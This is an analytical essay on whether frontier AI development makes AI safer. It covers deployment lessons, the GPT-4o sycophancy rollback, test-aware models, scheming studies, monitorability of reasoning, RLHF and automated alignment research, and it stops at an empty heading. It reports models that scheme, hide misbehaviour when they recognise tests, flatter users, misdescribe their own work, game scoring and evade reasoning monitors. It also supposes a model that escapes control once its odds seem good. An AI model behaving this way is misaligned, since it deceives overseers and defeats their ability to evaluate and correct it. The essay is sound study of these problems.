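He accepts that vaccines are protective overall. He worries that well-informed people often find the answer obvious but give opposite answers. Funders increasingly pay for work with this label, so a mistake can direct money to something dangerous.

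Sandberg thinks people disagree more about whether a technology is good overall than about what makes it safer. That reply works for seat belts but not for missile shields, where people disagree about whether the protection itself makes the world safer. A better reply is that some cases are fairly clear, as Nielsen himself says of flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft. He does not reject the idea, but wants independent people with different views to reassess each line of work regularly, so a laboratory's own judgement that its project is defensive would not be enough.

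In Nielsen's account of markets, companies have strong reasons to improve safety when failures immediately and visibly hurt their customers. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, crashed within a year, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm is delayed, hard to measure or falls on other people. A tool for inspecting models might have few customers even if everyone would benefit from it, while better reasoning is easy to sell. Funders might therefore begin with work like the inspection tool, which needs their money more, without first settling every disputed label.

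### What OpenAI chooses to advance

Pachocki revives part of Bostrom's early argument for superintelligence. He writes that the strongest reason he sees to keep training much smarter models quickly is to defend against other AI. Such models could secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents and invent new protections.

The need for defence is a real argument for frontier research, because an older model might be unable to detect or stop a stronger attacker. But the argument holds only if defenders benefit more than attackers from the new models, and if the defensive models are trustworthy. Pachocki says that defence will need aligned AI, but also that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. His account therefore implies that the need for defence does not justify unlimited speed.

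He also gives an example of OpenAI choosing between capabilities. The company believes it could make its models better at mathematics research with more focus, but it prioritizes recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research because it considers them more urgent. Although this is OpenAI's belief rather than an experimental result, it is good evidence that a frontier laboratory has some control over which skills improve first, so OpenAI can't easily claim that all capabilities have to advance together.

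In *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed Pachocki's admission that OpenAI focuses on self-improvement but disliked the choice. He would rather have AI that is better at mathematics or medical research and worse at improving itself. He thinks competition pushes laboratories the other way, and Pachocki partly confirms this when he says that OpenAI sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Forethought would put AI self-improvement under the control of an international project.

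OpenAI can argue that automated alignment research is protective work that should come early. In the safety tax model, it could greatly reduce the share of effort that safety requires. But Mowshowitz notes that an automated alignment researcher and an AI that improves AI look very similar. A system that can design experiments, write training code and analyse results could probably do either job. So whether OpenAI's priority reduces risk depends heavily on how much of the system's time and computing power for experiments goes to alignment.

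## Do lessons from released models hold for stronger ones?

Learning from each release makes AI safer only if the lessons still apply to the next, stronger model. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Nate Soares had disputed this in his comments on a draft of OpenAI's 2023 statement, which Sam Altman showed him. The draft said that deploying weaker systems would help avoid situations where developers get only one attempt. Soares did not expect this to help with the one-attempt problems he foresaw. In the published version, OpenAI promised only to minimise such situations.

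That promise is more modest, but one situation that allows only a single attempt is enough for Soares's objection. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky divide the development of AI into Before and After. Before, no AI is strong enough to kill everyone, so developers can watch their systems fail and correct them. After, some AI is that strong, and a serious failure would leave nobody to correct it. Developers then have to rely on lessons they learned Before and have never tested on an AI that strong. Soares can agree that developers learn a lot from weak systems, just as engineers learn a lot from testing a space probe on the ground. But some of a probe's faults appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it to repair it.

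### How a lesson can fail

Suppose a released model sometimes deletes users' files without asking. Its developer retrains it to ask first and writes a test for the problem, which the next model passes. The new model might still delete files in real use, because it recognised the test and asked permission only there. Or the developer might have changed its training method, so the old correction no longer works as well. OpenAI has warned that old insights may not settle how future systems behave, and this applies to changes in training method as well as strength.

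A lesson can also hold for a stronger model but no longer be good enough. If retraining cuts unwanted deletions to one in 10,000 tasks, someone who gives the model ten tasks a day will lose a file about once every three years. A company that gives it a million tasks a day will have a hundred deletions daily, and if the model can now access the backups, some of them will be permanent.

### Google DeepMind's continuity assumption

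Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful account of why lessons might carry over. It relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. The assumption does not cover the rate of progress in calendar time.

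So the assumption is compatible with a very fast takeoff. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used in frontier training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. If AI systems took over much of the research and inputs grew tenfold in two months instead, capabilities could still rise smoothly relative to inputs. Developers would go through the same steps but have two months to learn from each instead of 20. Shah and colleagues expect that AI would then have to do much of the safety work too, so safety would also depend on AI doing that work well.

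If the assumption holds, developers don't need safety methods that would work on an arbitrarily powerful AI. They can prepare for the abilities that the next few increases in scale could plausibly bring, test their methods on each new model, and revise them. Shah and colleagues' approach allows for some surprises, provided that they are rare, affect only narrow abilities, and don't take a model from incapable to reliable in one step. They also think releasing models can help, since users are likely to find abilities that the company has overlooked.

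They offer reasonable evidence. Large jumps have been rare in the history of technology, partly because after a breakthrough on one part of a problem, other parts usually still hold up progress. Average scores across many AI tests are also fairly predictable. In one study they cite, researchers could forecast these scores across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Individual tasks are less predictable, but they found only a few on which a model had jumped from guessing to more than 90% correct. In the two cases they describe, computing power had grown about tenfold or more.

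An error of 20 percentage points could matter a great deal when judging whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Shah and colleagues also warn that someone outside a company might discover a technique that makes an already released model much more capable. The release would then have helped cause a jump in capabilities, giving users everywhere abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

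The larger gap in the argument is that this evidence is about models' abilities, while many lessons from deployment are about their behaviour. Smooth growth in ability can produce a sudden change in behaviour. For example, a developer's models might try to escape its control only if they thought their chance of success was above 50%. If four successive models estimated their chances at 10, 20, 30 and 40%, all four would behave well. A fifth, only slightly more capable, might estimate 55% and try to escape, and the developer could not have predicted this from the behaviour of the first four.

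Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, thinks developers would get more warning than that. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, he criticises the book's comparison of AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings a bigger reward but the top one explodes and kills everyone. He thinks this doesn't match experience with AI so far. In the discussion that followed, he said that if alignment were failing, he would expect failures to grow as companies gave AI more to do, and to become visible long before one could kill everyone. Many copies of many models would be at work, and they would be unlikely to all wait for the right moment. He allowed that people might see the failures and still not fix them.

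A commenter on Barak's post replied that developers still need methods that work both Before and After, even if the move between them is continuous. Barak is probably right that a long series of imperfect systems would produce some warnings. But developers would mostly catch the systems that are bad at hiding, and these may be a poor guide to the ones that are good at it. A developer that responds to a warning also can't test its correction on an AI that could really take over.

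### The sycophantic update of April 2025

OpenAI's best example of learning from release began on 24 April 2025, when the company started releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that ChatGPT praised virtually any idea and even supported delusions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

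OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of the company's mistake. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. A small number of users had tried the update and seemed to like it, though some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the good results rather than the testers' impressions.

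OpenAI thinks a change in training was partly to blame. It had started basing part of the model's reward on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that sycophantic models may exploit the quirks of the people who rate them instead of giving better answers. This may also be why the small trial didn't catch the problem, since people who enjoy flattery will give a flattering model good ratings.

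OpenAI was quick to withdraw the update, finishing about five days after first releasing it. All users had it by Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The company then said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and block launches over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even if those problems were hard to measure and users seemed happy. It gave testers' impressions more weight and planned to let volunteers try some models early and comment on them directly. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

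OpenAI probably did not have to release the update to everyone to learn most of this. Its written guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, its staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its testers had noticed something. A suitable test might have caught the problem before launch. OpenAI implied that a smaller release might be enough when it planned an early trial with volunteers. But the small trial before launch also involved real users and missed the problem. The company needed to ask those users better questions.

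One lesson did depend on wide use. OpenAI said it had come to recognise how many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. Testers could not have discovered this habit before the public formed it. But people had formed it with earlier versions of ChatGPT, so OpenAI could have found out about it without releasing the sycophantic version.

The episode is also limited evidence about stronger models because the update was a new version of GPT-4o, not a more capable successor. OpenAI's lessons about procedure, such as listening to uneasy testers, should hold for almost any model, but a fix for sycophancy might not. Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw no easy fix and thought fully addressing the problem would require more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. The mistake was also easy to notice because every user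 could see the flattery, and easy to reverse because OpenAI still had the old version.

### Models that recognise tests

A model is harder to learn from if it behaves differently when its situation looks like a test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (September 2025) describes a joint study with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing other aims. The study measured how often models took covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. It reported that training the models to reason about a set of rules against deception reduced the rate of these actions from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

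This lesson appeared to carry over well. The tests included more than 180 situations, which different researchers had built independently of the training. But the trained models also recognised tests more often, and this affected their behaviour. Covert actions increased when researchers removed thoughts about being evaluated from a model's written reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such thoughts.

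Ordinary capabilities research can have the same side effect. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes an experimental training run in which the share of cases where the model showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% in an early version to 20.6% in a late one. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities and had no connection to scheming. Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo, asked how far anyone could trust the remaining 80% or so, since a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

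He expects the problem in any modern model trained this way. Researchers on the scheming study removed examples that mentioned evaluation from part of the training, but awareness of tests still rose. Anthropic found similar levels of awareness in two models it had trained differently. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones in a few months.

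OpenAI said in December 2026 that its models get better at detecting tests with each generation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Stronger models more easily detect made-up data, inconsistent answers from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem placed to provoke them. A new generation can therefore detect a test that the previous one treated as real work. This is a serious problem for learning by release, because a developer that finds a failure in public use will usually write a test for it and run that test on later models.

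Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better, though. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The test checked whether a model would respect warnings it came across during a task. Infobae reports that models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed this purpose, but in only 22.8% when they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material.

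Hsu and Arnesen also found in an experiment that telling a model only that it was under evaluation made no significant difference to its success rate, but telling it the correct purpose of the test or a wrong one changed the rate substantially, in opposite directions. The sample was small and the test cases matched real ones only approximately. Even so, the study is good evidence that a model's awareness of a test can make it look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer. The study also gives some support to OpenAI's case for release, because the researchers needed records of real use to discover that the test was misleading.

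### Reasoning that is harder to read

When a model behaves well in a test, developers can read its written reasoning for signs of why. The scheming study relied on this, and in it OpenAI warned that the field was unprepared for models that recognise tests and have unreadable reasoning. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers had also helped write a 2025 paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI.

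About a year later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning is much less informative to monitors. Its safety report, quoted in The Stack, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, including a significant drop from GPT-5.6 Sol across most output lengths. OpenAI also measures how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning, and Forkast reports that this score rose from 16.1% in Sol to 60.9% in Astra. The more control a model has, the less developers can rely on the text to show how it reached its decision.

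In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI pointed out that these findings came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Under ordinary instructions, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. So there is good evidence that Astra's reasoning would be less useful to a monitor if the model tried to hide it, but not that Astra usually does so.

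A change in the model's design may be one cause. Astra uses a technique that lets it repeat some of its internal calculations before it writes anything, so it can do more of its thinking without writing it down. Forkast links this technique to the less readable reasoning. Several experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less sure that the technique had made Astra itself harder to monitor, but feared that other companies would copy it and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

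Whatever the cause, developers had learned to use a safety method on one generation of models and found it less effective on a later one. OpenAI's researchers had anticipated this danger, but the company built and released the less readable model anyway. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI planned to deploy Astra with additional monitoring of its reasoning, which will help less if the reasoning has become less informative.

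### Better behaviour or better concealment?

Astra broke fewer rules than Sol and was harder to monitor. It may be better aligned, but better concealment could produce the same results. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that training against scheming might eliminate it or teach a model to hide it better, and that both would look the same from outside. A co-author of the scheming study raised the same problem as an objection to Barak's expectation that failures will keep getting larger. As companies train away the misbehaviour they can see, the rate of visible misbehaviour might fall to zero and look like progress.

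This objection does not justify dismissing every good result as concealment, because the size of an improvement gives a partial check on that explanation. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises tests at random, and the share it recognises rises from 2% to 20.6%, measured misbehaviour falls only from 9.8% to about 7.9%. For awareness alone to cut covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, the model would have to recognise about 97% of tests.

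However, the overall rate at which models recognise tests can't show whether awareness explains the improvement, because models may not recognise tests at random. Situations that tempt a model to misbehave often look the most artificial. If a model recognised a test only when it would otherwise have misbehaved, awareness in fewer than 13% of cases could explain the whole improvement.

Evidence from more realistic situations suggests that the improvement in the scheming study was partly real. In conversations that resembled ordinary use of ChatGPT, the same kind of training cut deception from 31.4% to 14.2%. This reduction was large but far smaller than the thirtyfold one in the scheming tests. OpenAI measured the two differently, so they are not directly comparable. It could not fully explain the gap, but named awareness of being evaluated as one possible reason.

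A small experiment in November 2026 produced a more worrying result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Anthropic models in a situation designed to tempt them to cheat, then added a line saying that the situation was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% to 7% in Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Four days earlier, peralice had reported that models often keep cheating even when they are obviously being tested.

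Fable 5.2 had also cheated in only about 10% of runs across a wider set of such tests, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. peralice at first thought Anthropic might have solved this kind of cheating, but then found that Fable 5.2 had given false descriptions of some of its solutions and had cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system. peralice concluded that it probably lied and exploited weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 did. peralice spent a couple of days on this work and called it very tentative, but it shows how a model's scores can improve much more than its behaviour.

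To tell real improvement from better concealment, developers would have to compare an older and a newer model on the same decisions while varying whether each model thinks it is being tested.

| Where developers measure misbehaviour | If the newer model is better aligned | If it only conceals better |
|---|---|---|
| In tests it recognises | lower | lower |
| In tests it takes for real work | lower | about the same |
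| In real use, checked against independent records | lower | about the same |
| In recognised tests, with its awareness suppressed | still low | higher again |

Researchers have already tried a version of the last comparison. In work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Hobbhahn described, they weakened internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. Weakening those features might have damaged the model in other ways, so a convincing study would also weaken unrelated features by the same amount and check that misbehaviour did not rise.

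Real use is the most informative comparison, but developers can't rely on the model's own account of what it did. They need separate records, such as which files it changed and whether its code produces the results it claims. They would also have to check about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10,000. A company could collect that many from its own staff or a limited group of customers, so the need for realistic evidence doesn't by itself justify releasing a model to everyone.

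None of these comparisons can reproduce the situation that concerns Soares. Developers can test a weaker model by giving it a convincing but fake opportunity to take over, but a model strong enough to succeed may also be strong enough to detect the fake. They can't test the stronger model with a real opportunity, because they might not survive if it took over.

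## Does safety research need more capable models?

If lessons from weak models may not hold for strong ones, safety researchers have a reason to want strong models to study. OpenAI said in 2023 that its best safety work had come from its most capable models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) calls the need for safety research on frontier systems a "major reason" for the company's existence.

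Anthropic conceded that experimental research does not automatically require frontier models, since researchers might learn enough from small ones. It gave four reasons for thinking they would not:

- Many of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level.
- Many safety methods work only on large models. Its examples were debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge, and Constitutional AI, in which a model corrects its answers against written principles.
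- Researchers have to see how safety methods and model behaviour change as models grow, because they want to make future models safe.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work with large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

Anthropic called this a difficult trade-off. Research done for safety might speed up the release of dangerous technology, but too much caution could leave the most careful researchers with systems far behind the frontier. *The Checklist*, a later plan by an Anthropic researcher, restates the argument under the heading "Not Missing the Boat on Capabilities", saying that the company's ability to do safety work "depends in large part on" access to the frontier.

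### Having a model, building it and building it first

All four of Anthropic's reasons support giving safety researchers access to strong models. Showing that these researchers should build the models themselves requires further argument, and showing that they should build them first requires still more.

In a footnote, Anthropic argued that it had to develop AI systems itself because a customer who can only send a model questions and read its answers can't examine its internal workings or retrain it. But to do that research, the customer needs only the model's weights and the chips to run them. Another company could provide both under secure conditions, or a government could require it to.

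The case for building models is therefore mostly practical. Frontier companies have commercial and security reasons not to share their weights, so a safety team could wait a long time for access. A team that trains its own model can also watch problems develop during training and try a different method. Anthropic also said that a safety-minded organisation needs practice in getting new research into real systems quickly. These are decent reasons for some careful people to build models, though they would be weaker if companies could share weights securely.

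None of the four reasons requires being first. Anthropic worried about falling "far behind the frontier", but a lab a few months behind can still study nearly everything the leader can. Anthropic's early conduct fits this. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deploying it only when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. The best argument for being first is that the leader might find a danger before anyone else has a model that poses it. But the leader would have this advance warning only until others caught up, which among the top American companies may now take a few weeks.

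"Frontier" can also mean either the strongest models that exist or models stronger than those. Safety researchers who need only the strongest existing models would still have them if every company stopped training tomorrow. Anthropic's first reason, that some dangers won't appear until AI reaches a certain level, is an argument for building stronger models, but it was a better one in 2023 than it is now. Back then, Anthropic described AI that understands its own situation and successfully deceives people as a speculative problem. Researchers can now study models that recognise safety tests and give false accounts of their own work.

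Anthropic also said that it did not know how hard alignment would be. If the problem is moderately hard, studying strong models could solve it, but if it is close to impossible, building a model strong enough to show this could itself be disastrous. Anthropic wrote that signs of the second case might be "sudden and hard to spot", and that it should act as if it might be in that case until it had good evidence otherwise. This caution is in tension with training ever stronger models to gather the evidence.

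To learn how deception develops, Anthropic proposed deliberately training deceptive tendencies into small models, but it did not plan to do this with models capable of serious harm. So even the company that argued most for frontier access wanted to run some of its most informative experiments on weak models.

### The backlog

Nate Soares has argued that safety researchers could work for years on the models that already exist. The researchers Scott Alexander consulted in 2023 told him that existing systems kept them fully occupied. Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published on Anthropic's research blog in 2026, that they had "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". If safety research is limited by the number of researchers, a stronger model mainly gives them one more thing to study, unless it can do some of the research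 itself.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a moratorium in 2023, argued that it would lower the quality of alignment research by limiting researchers to testing their ideas on GPT-4-level or weaker models. In her view, alignment researchers had achieved very little in the years before GPT-3, when they had no general system to experiment on and relied on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments.

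Events since then partly support her. A researcher confined to GPT-4 could not have measured how often today's models recognise tests, or found that their written reasoning had become harder to monitor. But Belrose's argument applies to every generation of models, since there will always be a better one to study, and it doesn't show how much another generation would add. A laboratory that trains a new model for safety research should at least be able to name an important experiment it can't do on the old one.

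### RLHF and the price of a useful safety method

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known safety method that also improved the product and made it easier to sell. People compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the first model so that its answers get high scores from the second. A model trained only to continue text might respond to a question with more questions. After RLHF, it is more likely to answer, and also more likely to refuse a request for help with a crime.

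Researchers use the term "capabilities externality" for a gain in general capability that comes as a side effect of safety research. RLHF is an imperfect example, because it mostly makes a model's existing abilities more useful. But a more useful model brings in more money for capabilities research.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought it was hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before anyone had put the basic solution into practice. Debate and several other proposals use the same technical ingredients as RLHF. Anthropic similarly claimed that Constitutional AI would not have been possible without RLHF.

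Christiano "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He expected the effect to be small because few people worked on safety and they were not trying to speed up AI progress.

One critic replied in the comments that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months and had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people had not noticed how much language models had improved. He thought that training it to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

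Two comparisons bear on this, but neither isolates the effect of RLHF. OpenAI had trained one version of GPT-3.5 to imitate the outputs that people rated most highly, and the next version with RLHF. Christiano had seen head-to-head tests in which the second was better by a real but modest amount, but commenters pointed out that OpenAI might have changed the training data too. The critic pointed instead to Microsoft's badly behaved Bing chatbot. One well-informed observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it with the next best alternative to RLHF. If so, RLHF might have determined whether a chatbot could make money. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that other models trained without RLHF did not.

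The two sides were closer than they first seemed, since both estimated that ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by weeks or months. The critic put total AI investment at $200–500 billion, which made $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5%, and Christiano was willing to accept that. He estimated that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the money ChatGPT attracted would go to projects aimed more directly at AGI. These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, and the critic credited RLHF with at least half of its impact. Neither of them could check the numbers.

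Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers' work made no difference, and if not, it did harm by speeding up capabilities. Christiano replied that most scientific work mainly makes discoveries happen sooner, and that any speedup in capabilities was a downside to weigh against the benefits, not proof that the work was harmful. He is right that the commenter's argument leaves out the benefits, but his reply also means that the speedup counts against the work even if someone else would have developed RLHF later. Nobody in the discussion estimated the benefits in weeks or any other unit that would allow a comparison.

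Christiano supplied some of the best evidence for Anthropic's claim that certain safety methods need large models. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he was off by about a factor of a hundred. Most of the follow-up work did poorly on GPT-3 and seemed to succeed only with later models. He considered this the most compelling argument against the value of his early work, because researchers could have waited for better models and worked in the meantime on something that succeeded at a smaller scale. This is a reason to do some safety research later, but it doesn't show that safety researchers should help develop stronger models sooner.

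He also thought that critics were wrong to focus on the invention of RLHF. If safety-minded people had done harm, he thought, they had more likely done it by helping to train large language models. That is a more serious problem for the frontier-access argument, which holds that safety-minded people should help train such models.

### Measuring the overlap

If the same work can improve both safety and capability, a company can describe ordinary capability progress as safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how often safety tests would allow this.

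They first gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score. They took the models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and scaled each test to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. That combination captured 70.8% of the variation in the 12 tests. The scores they list range from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

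Next they compared the models' rankings on this score and on each safety test. They scored every test so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

| Safety test | What it rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | answering questions about long texts (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 88.8% |
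| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | giving replies that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | resisting nonsense text designed to unlock harmful answers | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
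| WMDP (biology) | lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. So TruthfulQA was more closely correlated with general capability than the capability tests typically were with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests largely measured capability. A company could raise its score on those by training a bigger model, without doing any safety research.

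The study can't show whether a particular safety method is really capabilities research, because it compares different models instead of one model before and after the method. For example, the Brier score measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, but it also rewards accuracy, and the two had a 95.5% correlation across language models. A researcher who improves the Brier score of one fixed model without making it more accurate has still made its confidence more trustworthy. Ren and colleagues accepted this, but they expected companies under pressure to ignore any rule about holding the model fixed.

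Ren and colleagues also concluded that if bigger models do better on a safety problem anyway, safety researchers should work on something else. Problems that get worse with capability deserve more attention, and researchers have to check these on strong models. But Ren and colleagues found this trend in sycophancy without training a frontier model of their own.

The correlations are now dated, since all of the models are from 2024 or earlier. Richard Ren and others followed up in 2025 with MASK, a test that separates honesty from accuracy by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts its own beliefs. They found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest, so at least one property that older tests had confused with capability did not improve with scale.

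### AI agents as safety researchers

Capabilities research could also help safety by producing AI that does the safety research itself. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reported an early result on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, which usually leaves the strong model short of what it could achieve with correct answers. On small Qwen models, human researchers closed 23% of that gap, while AI agents closed 97% for about $18,000.

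In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten more familiar problems, including sycophancy, deception, power-seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small model (2 to 7 billion parameters) from another organisation, such as Google, Meta or Microsoft.

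An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. A second AI system checked the code for cheating. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one chip to train the model and could use the score to plan its next attempt. The agent was not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

The score combined three to five safety tests using a geometric mean, so a method had to improve results on every test to score above zero. Chen and colleagues also withheld one test per problem from the agents. The agents' top method beat the untrained model on all ten withheld tests. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

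For comparison with humans, 28 researchers who averaged two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, and Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150.

The comparison favored the agents. The people had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents saw the score after every attempt and tried roughly 150 methods per problem. The best of 150 scores is also likely to be partly luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would look about 8 points better than it was. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check for lost capability,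 so the agents had little to beat. The agents took 8.6 hours on the other four. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a direct comparison and that researchers at frontier laboratories might have done better.

They also started 30 new runs from a human idea, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This is better evidence that the agents didn't need human guidance on these problems, because the agents in both groups could test and revise their methods.

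The methods that improved safety also made the models worse at following precise instructions on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. In the reward hacking run, the model also lost 10 points on a mathematics test. These methods passed the check for lost capability because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. This safety research seems to have made the models less capable. That makes the result awkward as a product, but the research is a good example of safety work that doesn't speed up AI by making the model it improves more capable.

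In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The early version's score is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

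Chen and colleagues called the blog version of their study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized", which describes the results better. The agents could make improvements quickly because people had already identified each problem and built tests for it. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds that nobody checked whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

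Much of alignment research has no such tests. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, and three co-authors warn that even AI agents that aren't trying to sabotage anything might make systematic errors that neither they nor people notice. Developers would then fail to align the next model but be confident they had succeeded.

### Build stronger models or use the present ones?

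These experiments support using present models more than building stronger ones. Opus 4.8 already exists, and Anthropic has since released more capable models. If a shortage of human labour is holding safety research back, developers could run thousands of such agents on the backlog without training a new frontier model. The study also weakens the claim that safety research on small models is a waste of time, since methods the agents found on small models still worked on larger ones. But even the largest models in those tests were far below the frontier.

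A defender of frontier research can reply that such agents would not exist if development had stopped with GPT-4. That is probably true, and the agents are a real benefit of the research done since. The next generation might be able to work on alignment problems that have no ready-made tests. But agents can't work on failures that nobody has noticed yet, and Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no tests because they are new at the frontier or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to bother.

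A better AI researcher would also speed up capabilities research, which is the same problem as with OpenAI's automated alignment research. Chen and colleagues expect some alignment failures to show up only when an AI works for days at a time, so each experiment will take far longer than 30 minutes. They worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability.

Chen and colleagues used different agents for different tasks, so their results can't show how much a stronger agent adds. To find out, a laboratory could give an older and a newer model the same budget and the same safety problems, including some that only people can judge, and then repeat the comparison for capabilities research. If the newer model doubled the pace of safety research but tripled the pace of capabilities research, it would be hard to defend building it on safety grounds.

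## Does society adapt between releases?

OpenAI argued that releasing AI in steps would give people, governments and institutions time to adjust, and would also help safety researchers learn. The time needed depends on who has to adjust and to what. A bank that hears about cloned voices can change its rules on phone calls in a week. A parliament may need two years to pass a law, and some people who run old software will never update it.

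### Measuring adaptation

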